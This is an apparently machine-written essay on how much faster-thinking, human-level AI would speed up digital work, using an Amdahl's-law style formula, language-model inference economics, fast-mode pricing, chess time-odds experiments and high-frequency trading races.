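# Digital work where faster thinking by human-level AI pays off most

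## Fast minds of human ability, and work limited by thinking

Speed superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for a mind that does what a human mind does, but much faster. He introduced the term in the third chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that might surpass people. *Speed superintelligence*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, uses "a typical human mind" as the standard for comparison, so a mind of ordinary ability would qualify if it ran much faster.

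Bostrom's simplest example of a fast mind is a whole brain emulation (software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain) running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the passage.

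Some researchers who worry about machines that outthink people would rather build human-bounded AI, which is designed to keep the quality of its reasoning within the human range. The cognitive emulation proposal, for example, would do this by imitating human thought. Such an AI might still think fifty times faster than the person it imitates, but how much that helps depends heavily on the job. It may prove a theorem nearly fifty times sooner, but testing a drug on patients would still take about as long as it does now.

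### Three ways to exceed one person

An AI could outdo a single person by thinking faster, by running copies of itself in parallel or by reasoning better. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's similar division into speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

Serial speed is how fast one mind gets through thinking steps that depend on each other, as when each line of a calculation uses the result of the line before. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that even a mind only 10% faster gains more than a month of thinking time every year.

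The case for much larger speed differences starts from hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage from Bostrom's book that puts the peak speed of neurons at about 200 cycles per second and the speed of a modern microprocessor at about two billion. A brain can do little more than a hundred sequential operations per second, and compensates by doing an enormous number in parallel. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from this gap that a digital mind on 2025 hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a person, even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row.

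That argument is about what physics allows, not how fast the AI systems that companies actually build will be, and those systems learned from human text and do not copy neurons. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a far more modest estimate in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and he thought the systems of the day were already about that fast.

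Parallel copies are many instances of one system working at the same time. Here the advantage over biology is plain enough: a new human starts out helpless and knows nothing of what its parents learned, whereas a copied program has the original's skills from the first moment. Amodei imagines millions of instances. But copies only help with a job that splits into parts, and they have to spend effort keeping each other informed. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would, depending on who happens to be quick. (Even the fast searcher has to wait for pages to load, so the tenfold figure is a little too kind.)

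The guide also suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. Groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but the guide discounts this advantage because one fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. This seems right in principle, but in practice it matters that extra hardware can more readily be used to run more copies than to make one copy faster. Sotala noted in 2012 that recent gains in computing power had come increasingly from parallel processing, which does not speed up a single chain of thought.

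The remaining way is better reasoning. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a system at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", and the usual comparison is the gap between people and other animals. Human-bounded AI lacks this advantage but has the other two.

Readers discussing *Superintelligence 5* questioned how firm the line is between speed and quality of thinking. A person with pencil and paper can, very slowly, carry out any computation a computer can, so perhaps quality is only a form of speed. One reply was that carrying out a procedure is different from working out which procedure to carry out. A monkey with an infinitely fast computer, for example, still wouldn't know how to use it to get bananas. Another reader thought the line blurs because a mind that searches possible designs or proofs much faster may look, from outside, exactly like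 a better one. Both points seem sound to me, for small and large problems alike, so I would draw the line only roughly. A fast mind of human ability gets sooner to results that a capable person would have reached given enough years and patience.

### The falling teacup

The physical world seems slow to a fast mind. In a passage that Milan reproduces, Bostrom asks the reader to imagine having a mind that runs at 10,000 times its normal speed when a friend drops a teacup. You would watch the cup fall towards the carpet for several hours, and in that time you could order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

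He overestimates how long the fall would seem to take. A cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter to a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's. Waiting for a replacement is a bigger problem. If the shop's website takes a fifth of a second to respond to a click, the buyer waits more than half an hour for each page, and a parcel delivered in two days takes about fifty-five years of subjective time to arrive.

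*Superintelligence 5* summarizes Bostrom as suggesting that such a mind might cope partly by "being very tiny, or virtual". Tiny limbs can move back and forth much faster than large ones. Only the virtual option is open to AI today. AI can work on texts, programs and proofs, which change as fast as a computer can change them. But virtual things can also be slow, like the shop's website.

### Kelly against "thinkism"

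In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that the world is too slow for the Singularity, a scenario in which AI improves itself and then solves one technical problem after another within days. He thought its believers had confused intelligence with work. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that thinking smartly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it.

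Kelly's examples come from the laboratory. Nobody can find out how a cell ages just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data do not exist yet, and the experiments that would produce them take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation removes only part of the delay. A computer can run a model of a cell faster than the cell lives, but somebody then has to test the model against real cells, which develop at their usual speed.

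Kelly was writing about minds smarter than ours. His objection applies more strongly to a mind that is only faster, because a smarter mind might need fewer experiments than a human, while a fast mind of human ability presumably needs about as many. But he takes no examples from mathematics or programming, where the objection applies much less.

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply on another blog, argues that people often had every piece of a puzzle and failed to put it together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight was in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about thirty bronze gears, around 100 BC, and nothing of similar complexity followed for more than 1,400 years. More thought might have been enough in such cases.

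The other point is that a capable AI could run experiments faster and more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the informative ones to begin with. A higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one needs a thousand to learn. The post cites the Second World War as a precedent, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within six years. It estimates that innovation in those years ran at three to four times the pre-war rate, with the caveat that the exact factor is subjective.

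Much of this reply depends on AI reasoning better than humans do, so someone defending AI of only human ability can't use all of it. They would have to drop the ten-for-a-thousand claim. The balloon example is ambiguous, because a missing idea may require a better mind or only more hours of attention, and the historical record doesn't show which. The wartime example still applies, since the scientists were human, but they also had far more money and colleagues than before. Even by the post's own guess, all of that together made work only three or four times faster. Kelly seems to me broadly right about laboratories, and the reply broadly right that their pace isn't fixed.

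### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei proposes applying the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence, by looking at how much being smarter helps with a given task and on what timescale. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, and more pilots don't help much once it has run out of planes. He rejects both the view that better-than-human intelligence would bring an instant Singularity and the view that it would add very little.

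He lists five factors that limit those returns. First, the outside world has its own speed, and science often needs many experiments that each build on the last. Second, data may be missing, as in particle physics. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than current methods can. Fourth, people impose constraints, such as laws, clinical-trial rules and unwillingness to change habits. Fifth, nothing can break physical laws.

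The first factor applies to digital work too, because Amodei counts "even our existing software infrastructure" among the things that move only so fast, along with cells, animals, hardware and communication with people. In defining powerful AI, he also says that the response time of the software it uses may limit its speed. Programmers built most of that software for human users, who don't mind a second's delay or a job that runs overnight, but these delays matter much more to a user fifty times faster.

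Amodei also thinks the limits loosen with time, as intelligent agents find ways around them. Slow software is an unusually easy limit to get around, since a fast programmer can rewrite it far sooner than anyone could change a mouse's metabolism.

His list is about a mind smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, so it needs some sorting before it applies to speed. Missing data and chaos limit what any amount of thinking can find out. The pace of the outside world and the constraints from people mostly determine how long a thinker has to wait, which is the part that can be put into a formula.

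### Five steps and a formula

Almost any task breaks down into five steps, though a worker may go round some of them many times:

1. think about what to do;
2. act, by typing a command or by moving a pipette;
3. wait for feedback from a test, an experiment or a correspondent;
4. verify, that is, check that the result is correct, by machine or by people;
5. have the result accepted by whoever has to approve, publish, buy or install it.

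Faster thinking shortens the first step. It also shortens the second if the action is done on a computer, but hardly at all if the action is physical. It doesn't shorten the third. Verification gets faster when the AI can check the result by reasoning, but stays slow when a person has to read it. Acceptance usually gets no faster, because it depends on how quickly people decide.

Now take a task that a person finishes in some fixed time. Let the waiting share w be the part of that time that faster thinking does not shorten, and let the speed factor k be how many times faster than a person the AI does the rest. The new duration, as a fraction of the old, is the unchanged waiting plus the compressed thinking, w + (1 − w)/k. The overall speedup S is the inverse:

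S = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper. In Sotala's version, a fraction f of a program can run in parallel on n processors, and the speedup is 1/((1 − f) + f/n). Replacing 1 − f with w and n with k gives the earlier expression.

At a speed factor of 50, which is in the middle of Amodei's range, a task that is half waiting goes about 2 times faster. A task with 5% waiting goes about 14 times faster, and one with 1% waiting goes about 34 times faster. The table includes other speeds, such as Bostrom's 10,000.

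| Waiting share w | k = 10 | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 | Ceiling (1/w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 33.6 | 50.3 | 99.0 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 10,000 | none |

Such small waits matter because they stay the same length when thinking speeds up. Consider a 100-hour programming job that includes three hundred tests of one minute each. The tests take five hours in total, which a human programmer hardly notices. At k = 50, the other ninety-five hours, spent thinking, shrink to 1.9, but the tests still take five. The whole job then takes 6.9 hours, and waiting has grown from a twentieth of that time to nearly three quarters.

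Beyond that point, faster thinking saves little time, because even an infinitely fast thinker would need the five hours. Cutting each test to thirty seconds, with k still at 50, brings the job down to 4.4 hours, which no increase in thinking speed could achieve.

The gain falls to about half of k when the waiting takes as long as the compressed thinking, which happens at w = 1/(k + 1). This threshold shrinks as k grows, so fewer jobs can use the speed of a faster mind. For k = 50 it is about 2%, or 47 minutes in a forty-hour week. For k = 10,000 it is about fourteen seconds.

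The formula treats the task as fixed, but people who get a faster tool often take on a bigger job. Sotala cites Gustafson's 1988 observation that, in practice, the part of a problem that can run in parallel grows as data is added, while the serial part stays the same. A fast mind might likewise use the spare hours to think harder between experiments and so need fewer of them, which would lower w itself. This part of the reply to Kelly still applies to a mind of human ability. The formula also measures how soon one task ends, not total output. An AI that is waiting on one job can work on another, so it can get a lot done in a day without finishing any single job much sooner.

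### Digital is not the same as thought-bound

Work is thought-bound if its duration is nearly all thinking, so that w is close to zero. It is world-bound if its duration is mostly waiting for experiments, machines, institutions or people. Few records of working time are detailed enough to yield an exact w for a whole field, but four questions give a fair idea of it:

- Are the inputs and outputs digital?
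- Is feedback fast?
- Is verification cheap?
- Can someone use the result without anyone's permission?

Each question corresponds to one of the steps after thinking, and one bad answer can spoil the speedup. The last question, about permission, is easy to overlook because permission seems to come after the work. Uncomfortably, the work that can go ahead without permission includes things nobody would allow, such as breaking into a company's network.

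Some digital work is not thought-bound, because much of the time goes to waiting rather than thinking. A patent application is a text file that a lawyer submits over the internet, but it then waits for an examiner. A climate simulation is entirely digital, but the scientist who starts it may spend the next month waiting for a supercomputer. Work can also be thought-bound without being digital. A mathematician at a blackboard spends almost no time waiting, and only has to type up the argument to make the work digital as well.

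Bostrom's example of a PhD thesis falls somewhere in between. A student in a purely theoretical subject might spend four years thinking and writing, with the thesis existing only as a computer file, and the examiners might then take two months. At 10,000 times human speed, the student would finish within a few hours, but the examiners would still take two months, so the degree would arrive in about one twenty-fifth of the time.

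## How fast AI systems run and what more speed costs

For today's AI, the speed factor k depends on how quickly a language model produces text. Systems such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude work through hard problems largely by writing out their reasoning, so the same model reasons faster if it writes faster. Both companies charge for extra speed.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. To produce each token, it passes the text so far (the user's question plus whatever it has already written) through layers of arithmetic that calculate a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. A chain of reasoning 3,000 words long takes about 4,000 of these passes.

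The passes can't run in parallel, because each one needs the token that the previous one produced. When the model reads a question, all the tokens already exist, so it can process them together. This lets it read a long document much faster than it could write one.

Every pass uses the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. They sit in memory beside the processor, usually a graphics chip (GPU), which has to fetch them again for each new token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how long this takes. Suppose a model has N parameters of p bytes each, the memory delivers B bytes per second, the chip does C operations per second, and b users' requests run at once. Then:

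time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Here pN/B is the time to read the parameters, and 2Nb/C is the time to do the arithmetic, at about two operations per parameter for each user. The chip does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

The H100, the Nvidia chip that Erdil mostly uses, can read at most 3.3 trillion bytes per second from its memory. Reading all the parameters of a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters therefore takes at least 21 milliseconds. The chip has to do this for each token, so the model can't generate more than about 47 tokens per second for a single user. The arithmetic for each token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the chip's arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time.

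### Why faster costs more

Providers fill that idle time by batching, which means serving many users each time the chip reads the parameters. In this example, about 300 requests can share a reading before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. With a batch that size, each user pays for about a three-hundredth of the chip and waits no longer than without batching.

Speed starts to conflict with cost when a provider wants more than 47 tokens per second. The provider can split the model across many chips, so that each reads only its own part. But the chips then have to combine their partial results about four times in every layer, and this takes longer the more chips there are. Past a certain number of chips, splitting the model further makes it slower. In a simple version of Erdil's model, Meta's Llama 3 70B peaks at 234 tokens per second on 26 H100s. GPT-4, if outside analysts are right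 about its design, peaks at 56 tokens per second on 173 H100s.

Every extra user also adds data that the chips must pass to each other. A provider that wants more speed must therefore use smaller batches, which leaves fewer customers to share the cost. In Erdil's fuller model, GPT-4 reaches 106 tokens per second when 460 chips serve a single customer. At his rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that costs roughly $2,400 per million tokens. At 61 tokens per second, 100 chips can serve 213 customers at once for $4.53 per million. Running about 1.7 times as fast therefore costs about five hundred times as much per token. Smaller increases in speed cost far less, but the cost climbs more steeply as speed rises.

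Both GPT-4 figures from the fuller model already include speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. The large model can check them all in one pass because, like the tokens in a user's question, they already exist. The rule for accepting or rejecting drafted tokens gives each possible output exactly the same probability as the large model would on its own. Erdil calculates that if Llama 3.1 405B accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, its speed rises from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost per token. OpenAI lists speculative decoding among its ways to make GPT-5.6 faster and cheaper to run.

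Erdil's rule of thumb is that a model's time per token grows with the square root of its number of parameters, so a model four times the size writes half as fast. Google's PaLM models fit this well, taking 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. New hardware has helped only modestly. Across the three generations of Nvidia chips that Erdil compares, each new one delivered about 25% more tokens per second at the same cost per token.

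### Model speeds and human speeds

The leading models of late 2026 write at around 50 tokens per second. Vercel, a company that routes requests to many providers' models, put OpenAI's most capable model at 47 in September on its page *GPT-6 Astra*. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5. Faster versions are available at higher prices. In *The Sol Also Rises*, the commentator mtslive estimates about 150 for Claude Opus 4.8 in its "fast mode". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 750 on specialised chips.

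The table sets these beside rough, commonly used figures for adults, converted at three quarters of a word per token.

| | Tokens per second | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 1 | 40 |
| Person speaking | 3 | 150 |
| Person reading silently | 5 | 240 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 47 | 2,100 |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 2,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | 150 | 6,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on specialised chips | 750 | 34,000 |

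At standard speed, a leading model writes nine or ten times faster than people read and more than fifty times faster than they type. That is roughly the range of 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei had in mind. Typing speed overstates how fast people write, because hardly anyone composes an argument as fast as they can type.

### Why token rate is a poor measure of thinking speed

People do much of their thinking without putting it into words, while a model may write thousands of words to reach the same conclusion. Suppose an engineer finds a fault in ten minutes, and a model finds it after writing 15,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, the model writes some fifteen times faster than the engineer talks, but it needs five minutes to find the fault, so it is only twice as fast (k = 2). At 750 tokens per second, it needs twenty seconds and is 30 times as fast (k = 30).

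A model can generate more reasoning text without improving the result. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), a study of machine translation, compared models that reason before translating with models that translate directly. Reasoning made translation much more expensive, and the translations scored about one percentage point lower on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. Translation may be unusual in needing so little deliberation.

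Models also differ in how much they write. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, with 85% fewer output tokens. If both wrote at the same rate, Sol would finish writing in about a seventh of the time. The amount of text in a token also varies between models. According to the blog Build Fast with AI, Claude Opus 4.7 splits the same text into up to 35% more tokens than its predecessor, so 61 tokens per second from the new model might contain no more words than 45 from the old one.

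Anyone who wants to know k therefore has to time whole tasks.

### Fast mode

In February 2026 Anthropic started selling a faster version of Claude Opus 4.6, then its leading model. The company said it ran at 2.5 times the normal speed, according to a blog note by the programmer Simon Willison (*Claude*, 2026). The price was six times normal, at $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for standard service (The Decoder, *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*).

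Anthropic's fast mode is the clearest real case of a single mind made faster. The developer documentation, *Fast mode*, describes it as the same model in a faster configuration, with no change in intelligence or capabilities. If a job finishes sooner in fast mode, the cause can't be better reasoning or extra copies of the model.

If a model generates output 2.5 times as fast (k = 2.5), but a fifth of the job is spent waiting for tests to run and web pages to load (w = 0.2), the formula gives a speedup of 1/(0.2 + 0.8/2.5), or about 1.9. In an hour-long job, the 12 minutes of waiting stay the same and the 48 minutes of writing shrink to about 19, for a total of about 31 minutes. Anthropic says that fast mode mainly raises the output rate, not the speed of the first response, so the pause before the model's first token also counts mostly as waiting.

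The premium has since fallen a lot. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports fast-mode prices of $10 and $50 for Opus 4.8, twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed. By November 2026, Anthropic was charging $8 and $40 for fast mode on the newer Opus 5.5.

OpenAI's offer changed similarly. In May, according to OpenAI's *Speed*, users of its programming tool Codex could run GPT-5.5 at 1.5 times normal speed for 2.5 times the credits. By late August, according to its *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times normal speed for $8 and $40, and guaranteed more than 80 tokens per second.

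These prices are easier to judge as dollars per hour saved. Opus 4.8 writes 56 tokens per second at standard speed, so a million tokens take about five hours. Fast mode cuts that to two hours and adds $25 to the output bill, or about $8 for each hour saved. At the original sixfold markup and the same writing speed, each hour saved would have cost about $42. Input tokens cost extra in both cases and can be a large part of the bill in a long session. Even so, a company with a programmer sitting idle while the model writes would probably pay for fast mode.

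There is much less reason to pay for speed when nobody is waiting. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and quick rounds of changes to code, and standard mode for long tasks that run unattended. This advice fits poorly with one of Erdil's estimates, inferred from the speeds that providers offered in 2024, that customers value a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed. Taken literally, a token that arrives 2.5 times faster would be worth nearly sixteen times as much, and almost everyone would have bought fast mode even at six times the price. The estimate probably describes people who watch the answer appear on a screen, not agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) left to work overnight.

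### Specialised chips

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced a mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times its standard speed for a small group of customers. It uses chips from Cerebras, each the size of a whole silicon wafer. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), a post on Cerebras's own blog, explains the design. A GPU stores most of a large model in separate memory and has to fetch the parameters repeatedly. A Cerebras chip has 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer, so the parameters stay in place while the computation passes through the model's layers from one wafer to the next.

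Er attributes the slowness of GPUs to memory bandwidth, whereas Erdil concludes that communication delays matter more for models spread over many chips. The two accounts are compatible, because bandwidth limits speed when a model runs on a few chips, and communication becomes the limit once a provider has added more chips to increase bandwidth. A wafer-scale chip should help with both, because parts of a model that would sit on separate GPUs share one piece of silicon.

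Cerebras also timed whole tasks by running Sol at standard and Ultrafast speed, with the same reasoning setting, on GDPval, a benchmark of office and professional work. Ultrafast finished 5.6 times faster with no loss of quality. This is a vendor's test of its own product, but the result is easier to believe because it is less flattering than the headline figure of 14.

Running the formula backwards gives a rough estimate of how much of the original time was spent waiting. If k was 14, a speedup of 5.6 implies a share of about 12%. If k was only 10 in practice, the share was about 9%. This isn't quite the w of the earlier examples, because the baseline here is the standard-speed AI and not a person. Even so, with 12% waiting, no chip could make these tasks more than about nine times faster unless something also shortened the waits.

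Asianet Newsable's *Cerebras Teams Up With Gimlet Labs For AI Inference Cloud* reports a target of up to 3,000 tokens per second for the next round of hardware, four times Ultrafast's rate. By the same arithmetic, quadrupling the token rate would raise the speedup on the GDPval tasks only from 5.6 to about 7.6.

The speedup over standard mode has not grown with each release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026 and claims that its Ultrafast mode runs at up to 4.5 times standard speed, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*. The $200-a-month subscription includes Ultrafast for the cheaper Sol model, and the $500-a-month subscription also includes it for Astra.

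### Timing an agent against a person

A fast mode's speedup is relative to the same AI running more slowly. Measuring k relative to people requires giving a person and an agent the same task and timing each until the result is acceptable. The agent's time should include its failed attempts and any time people spend checking and repairing its work.

A second test by Cerebras shows how easily such a comparison goes wrong. Sol in Ultrafast mode answered all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems in many subjects, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, or about 16 seconds per question. If we guess that an expert would take ten minutes per question, the model would seem 37 times faster.

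But part of the advantage is breadth of knowledge, since no single expert could answer questions in chemistry, economics and literature at this level. A model can also finish the exam with most of its answers wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on this test when it came out, with just 46% of its answers correct. And if the model worked on several questions at once, sixteen seconds measures its overall output, not the time it took on any one question. The figure of 37 could therefore combine speed, quality and parallel copies, and count wrong answers as finished work.

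Comparing two AI models has some of the same problems. Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes to complete the exam, about seven times as long as Sol, with comparable accuracy. But Er puts the difference in output speed at eleven times. The models may have written different amounts or waited for different lengths of time. Tamindir's *GPT-6.1 Terra Geldi, Sol'un Yarı Fiyatına 3 Kat Hızlı Çalışıyor* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.1 Terra finishes tasks more than three times faster than GPT-6.1 Sol. Terra is a different model, so this comparison doesn't isolate speed as fast mode does.

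Time horizons measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how fast it does them. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimates how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person needs for it, before a model's success rate falls to a stated level, often 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person four hours, and it might spend five minutes or two days on one of them. Switching the model to fast mode would not change its horizon unless the test had a time limit.

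Almost none of the measured gains from current AI come from speed alone, because today's systems differ from people in other ways too. They know more facts than any person, make mistakes that a competent person wouldn't, and often work in groups. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, can plan a job and hand it to hundreds of copies of itself. When such a system finishes a week's work in an afternoon, one can't tell from the elapsed time how much of the gain came from serial speed, how much from parallel copies, and how much from knowing things that a person would have had to look up.

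Such results are probably too optimistic for human-bounded AI, which would lack the superhuman breadth. The size of the error is hard to estimate and may differ by field. A better experiment would run one copy of a model at two speeds on tasks that people had also been timed on. Cerebras's GDPval comparison already varies only the speed, so the main addition would be timed human results.

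## What finishing sooner is worth: chess clocks and trading races

The time saved by finishing a job sooner can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on what happens in that time, so doing a job in a fifth of the time doesn't make it worth five times as much. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) reviews the reasons people want faster computation. The ones that matter most for digital work are producing more, meeting a deadline, beating a rival and having a discovery early.

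### Why people want results sooner

The simplest reason to value speed is that it increases output. A programmer who works twice as fast can finish two programs in the time of one, though Sandberg points out that the value doubles only if the extra supply doesn't lower the price. Running parallel copies increases output about as well as speed does, as long as there are enough separate jobs.

When a task has a deadline, speed may be worthless up to some threshold and then suddenly valuable. Japan's earthquake warning system detects a quake and stops trains before the wave reaches them, so a slightly slower system might save nobody. Once a system is fast enough, more speed usually helps less. A car airbag's controller has to decide whether to inflate the bag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Electronics could do that in the early 1970s, and since then faster chips have mostly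 made the decision more sophisticated.

When several people race for one prize, only finishing first counts. Sandberg calls such contests "fastest takes all" and warns that they favour speed over quality and safety.

He values discoveries using an account by Bostrom, in which a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. The discovery is therefore worth only what people gain from having the information during that interval. Suppose a better scheduling method saves airlines $1 million a day, and someone else would have found it thirty days later. Finding it now is worth $30 million, even if the method goes on to save billions. If many equally fast AIs work on the same problem, each one's discovery may be worth very little, because another AI would have made it an hour later.

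Waiting to start a long calculation can even make it finish sooner. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, a calculation that would take five years on today's machine would take two and a half on one available eighteen months from now. Someone who waits for the new machine finishes a year earlier than someone who starts today.

### Chess with more time

A fast thinker can finish early, or it can do more thinking and finish at the same time as everyone else. Chess is a good place to measure what the extra thinking is worth, because a player needs no experiments, data or permission, and the clock mainly limits how much the player can think.

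It is hard to measure the value of extra thinking time from human games. Russek and colleagues (2025) studied 12.5 million games played on Lichess in 2019. According to Lichess, they ran the games through Stockfish 14, a chess engine much stronger than any person, to see whether players take the benefit of further thought into account. Their answer is the paper's title, *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. But if people think longest in the positions that need it most, their slow and quick moves come from different kinds of position, so comparing them doesn't show what an extra minute is worth. Comparing a player's ratings in fast and slow chess doesn't help either, because Lichess calculates them separately, and each rating only compares the player with others who had the same amount of time.

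Engines avoid this problem, since an engine can play a copy of itself that has twice as long to think. The usual measure of the result is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The expected score per game is 0.5 for equally rated players, 0.64 for a player rated 100 points above the opponent, and 0.91 for one rated 400 points above.

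rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* (2021), an informal but large set of experiments, measured the gain for eleven engines. One copy had an average of one second per move and the other had two, then two against four, and so on up to eight against sixteen. The table shows how many Elo points each doubling added for five of them.

| Engine (approximate rating) | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
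|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 (3700) | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.0 (3600) | 68 | 52 | 45 | 29 |
| Stockfish 11 (3500) | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Clover 2.4 (3200) | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Fruit 2.1 (2700) | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

For Stockfish 14, the first doubling was worth 38 points, which the formula converts to an expected score of 55.4%. Draws count as half a win, and 84% of the games were draws, so they contributed about 42 percentage points of that score. The copy with twice the time therefore won about 13% of games and lost about 3%, or about five wins for every loss. In most games, the extra time made no difference to the result.

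Each doubling tends to add less than the one before, and strong engines gain less than weak ones. A contributor to *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most*, a thread on a chess-programming forum, explains that an engine that already plays almost perfectly can't improve much. The longer it thinks about a move, the less often it switches to a different one. Uri Blass, who started the thread, says that a doubling used to add about 70 points but adds almost nothing for today's best engines. The experiments show somewhat larger gains than he describes for today's engines, but they used only seconds per move, and serious games allow minutes.

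The same pattern appeared earlier. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tested the older Stockfish 8 in the same way, giving one side 90 seconds for forty moves and the other 45. Participants in discussions of such tests estimate that doubling an engine's computing time gains around 300 points when it has very little time, but only about 30 after some ten doublings. They also warn that matches between copies of one engine exaggerate the gains, so the figures in the table are probably too high for games against other opponents.

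### Can more time replace better judgement?

The same table shows roughly how much extra time a weaker engine needs to match a stronger one. Stockfish 11 is about 200 points behind Stockfish 14. Based on its own measured gains, it would close that gap with four to eight times as long per move. Fruit is about 1,000 points behind. Even if every further doubling of its time still added 112 points, Fruit would need about nine doublings, or roughly 500 times as long. The true figure is likely higher because the gains shrink.

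Speed can therefore make up for a modest difference in quality much more easily than a large one. An AI that thinks fifty times faster than a person gets between five and six doublings of thinking time. If each doubling added 112 points to its rating, its expected score against an equally able opponent at normal speed would be about 97%. With only 25 points per doubling, it would be about 69%.

The two versions of Stockfish also judge positions differently, with Stockfish 11 using rules that people wrote and Stockfish 14 using a neural network. According to rebel13.nl, the shrinking returns suggest that, for the best engines, judging positions well may now matter more than searching further ahead. If so, extra time does little to make up for poorer judgement.

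Applying these numbers outside chess is risky. The rules define every legal move, an engine can calculate the exact position each one leads to, and programmers have spent decades making engines better at using extra time. A researcher choosing a topic has no complete list of options and may spend the extra hours following the wrong idea. Longer reasoning did not help the translation models in the earlier comparison. But the gains in chess shrink partly because play can't get better than perfect, and a draw is often the best result available. Most open-ended work is nowhere near perfect, so extra thought might keep helping for longer. Finishing early also earns nothing in chess, while in some other fields it is worth far more than a better answer.

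### How a trading race works

Electronic trading is the clearest case of being paid to arrive first. Firms called market makers post quotes, which are offers to buy or sell at stated prices. They earn the spread, the gap between their buying price and their slightly higher selling price. If news changes what a share is worth, a market maker's quote becomes stale, and other firms try to trade against it before the market maker can withdraw it. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage (latency means delay).

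Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two securities that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares: a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and SPY, a fund whose shares trade around New York. Their prices move together almost perfectly over an hour or a minute, but are almost uncorrelated over a millisecond. On 9 August 2011, at 1:51:39.59 p.m., the futures price jumped by about 2.5 index points before SPY moved. SPY tracks a tenth of the index, so for a moment its shares were roughly 25 cents too cheap.

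A race of this kind goes as follows:

1. The futures price jumps in Chicago.
2. The news reaches the exchanges around New York about four milliseconds later at the earliest, because it can't travel faster than light.
3. A market maker that has offered to sell SPY at the old price sends a message to cancel the offer.
4. Other firms, which receive the same news at the same time, send orders to buy at the old price.
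5. The exchange's computer deals with the messages one at a time. If the cancellation comes first, nobody gets the cheap shares. If a purchase order comes first, that firm gets them, and the exchange tells everyone else that they were too late.

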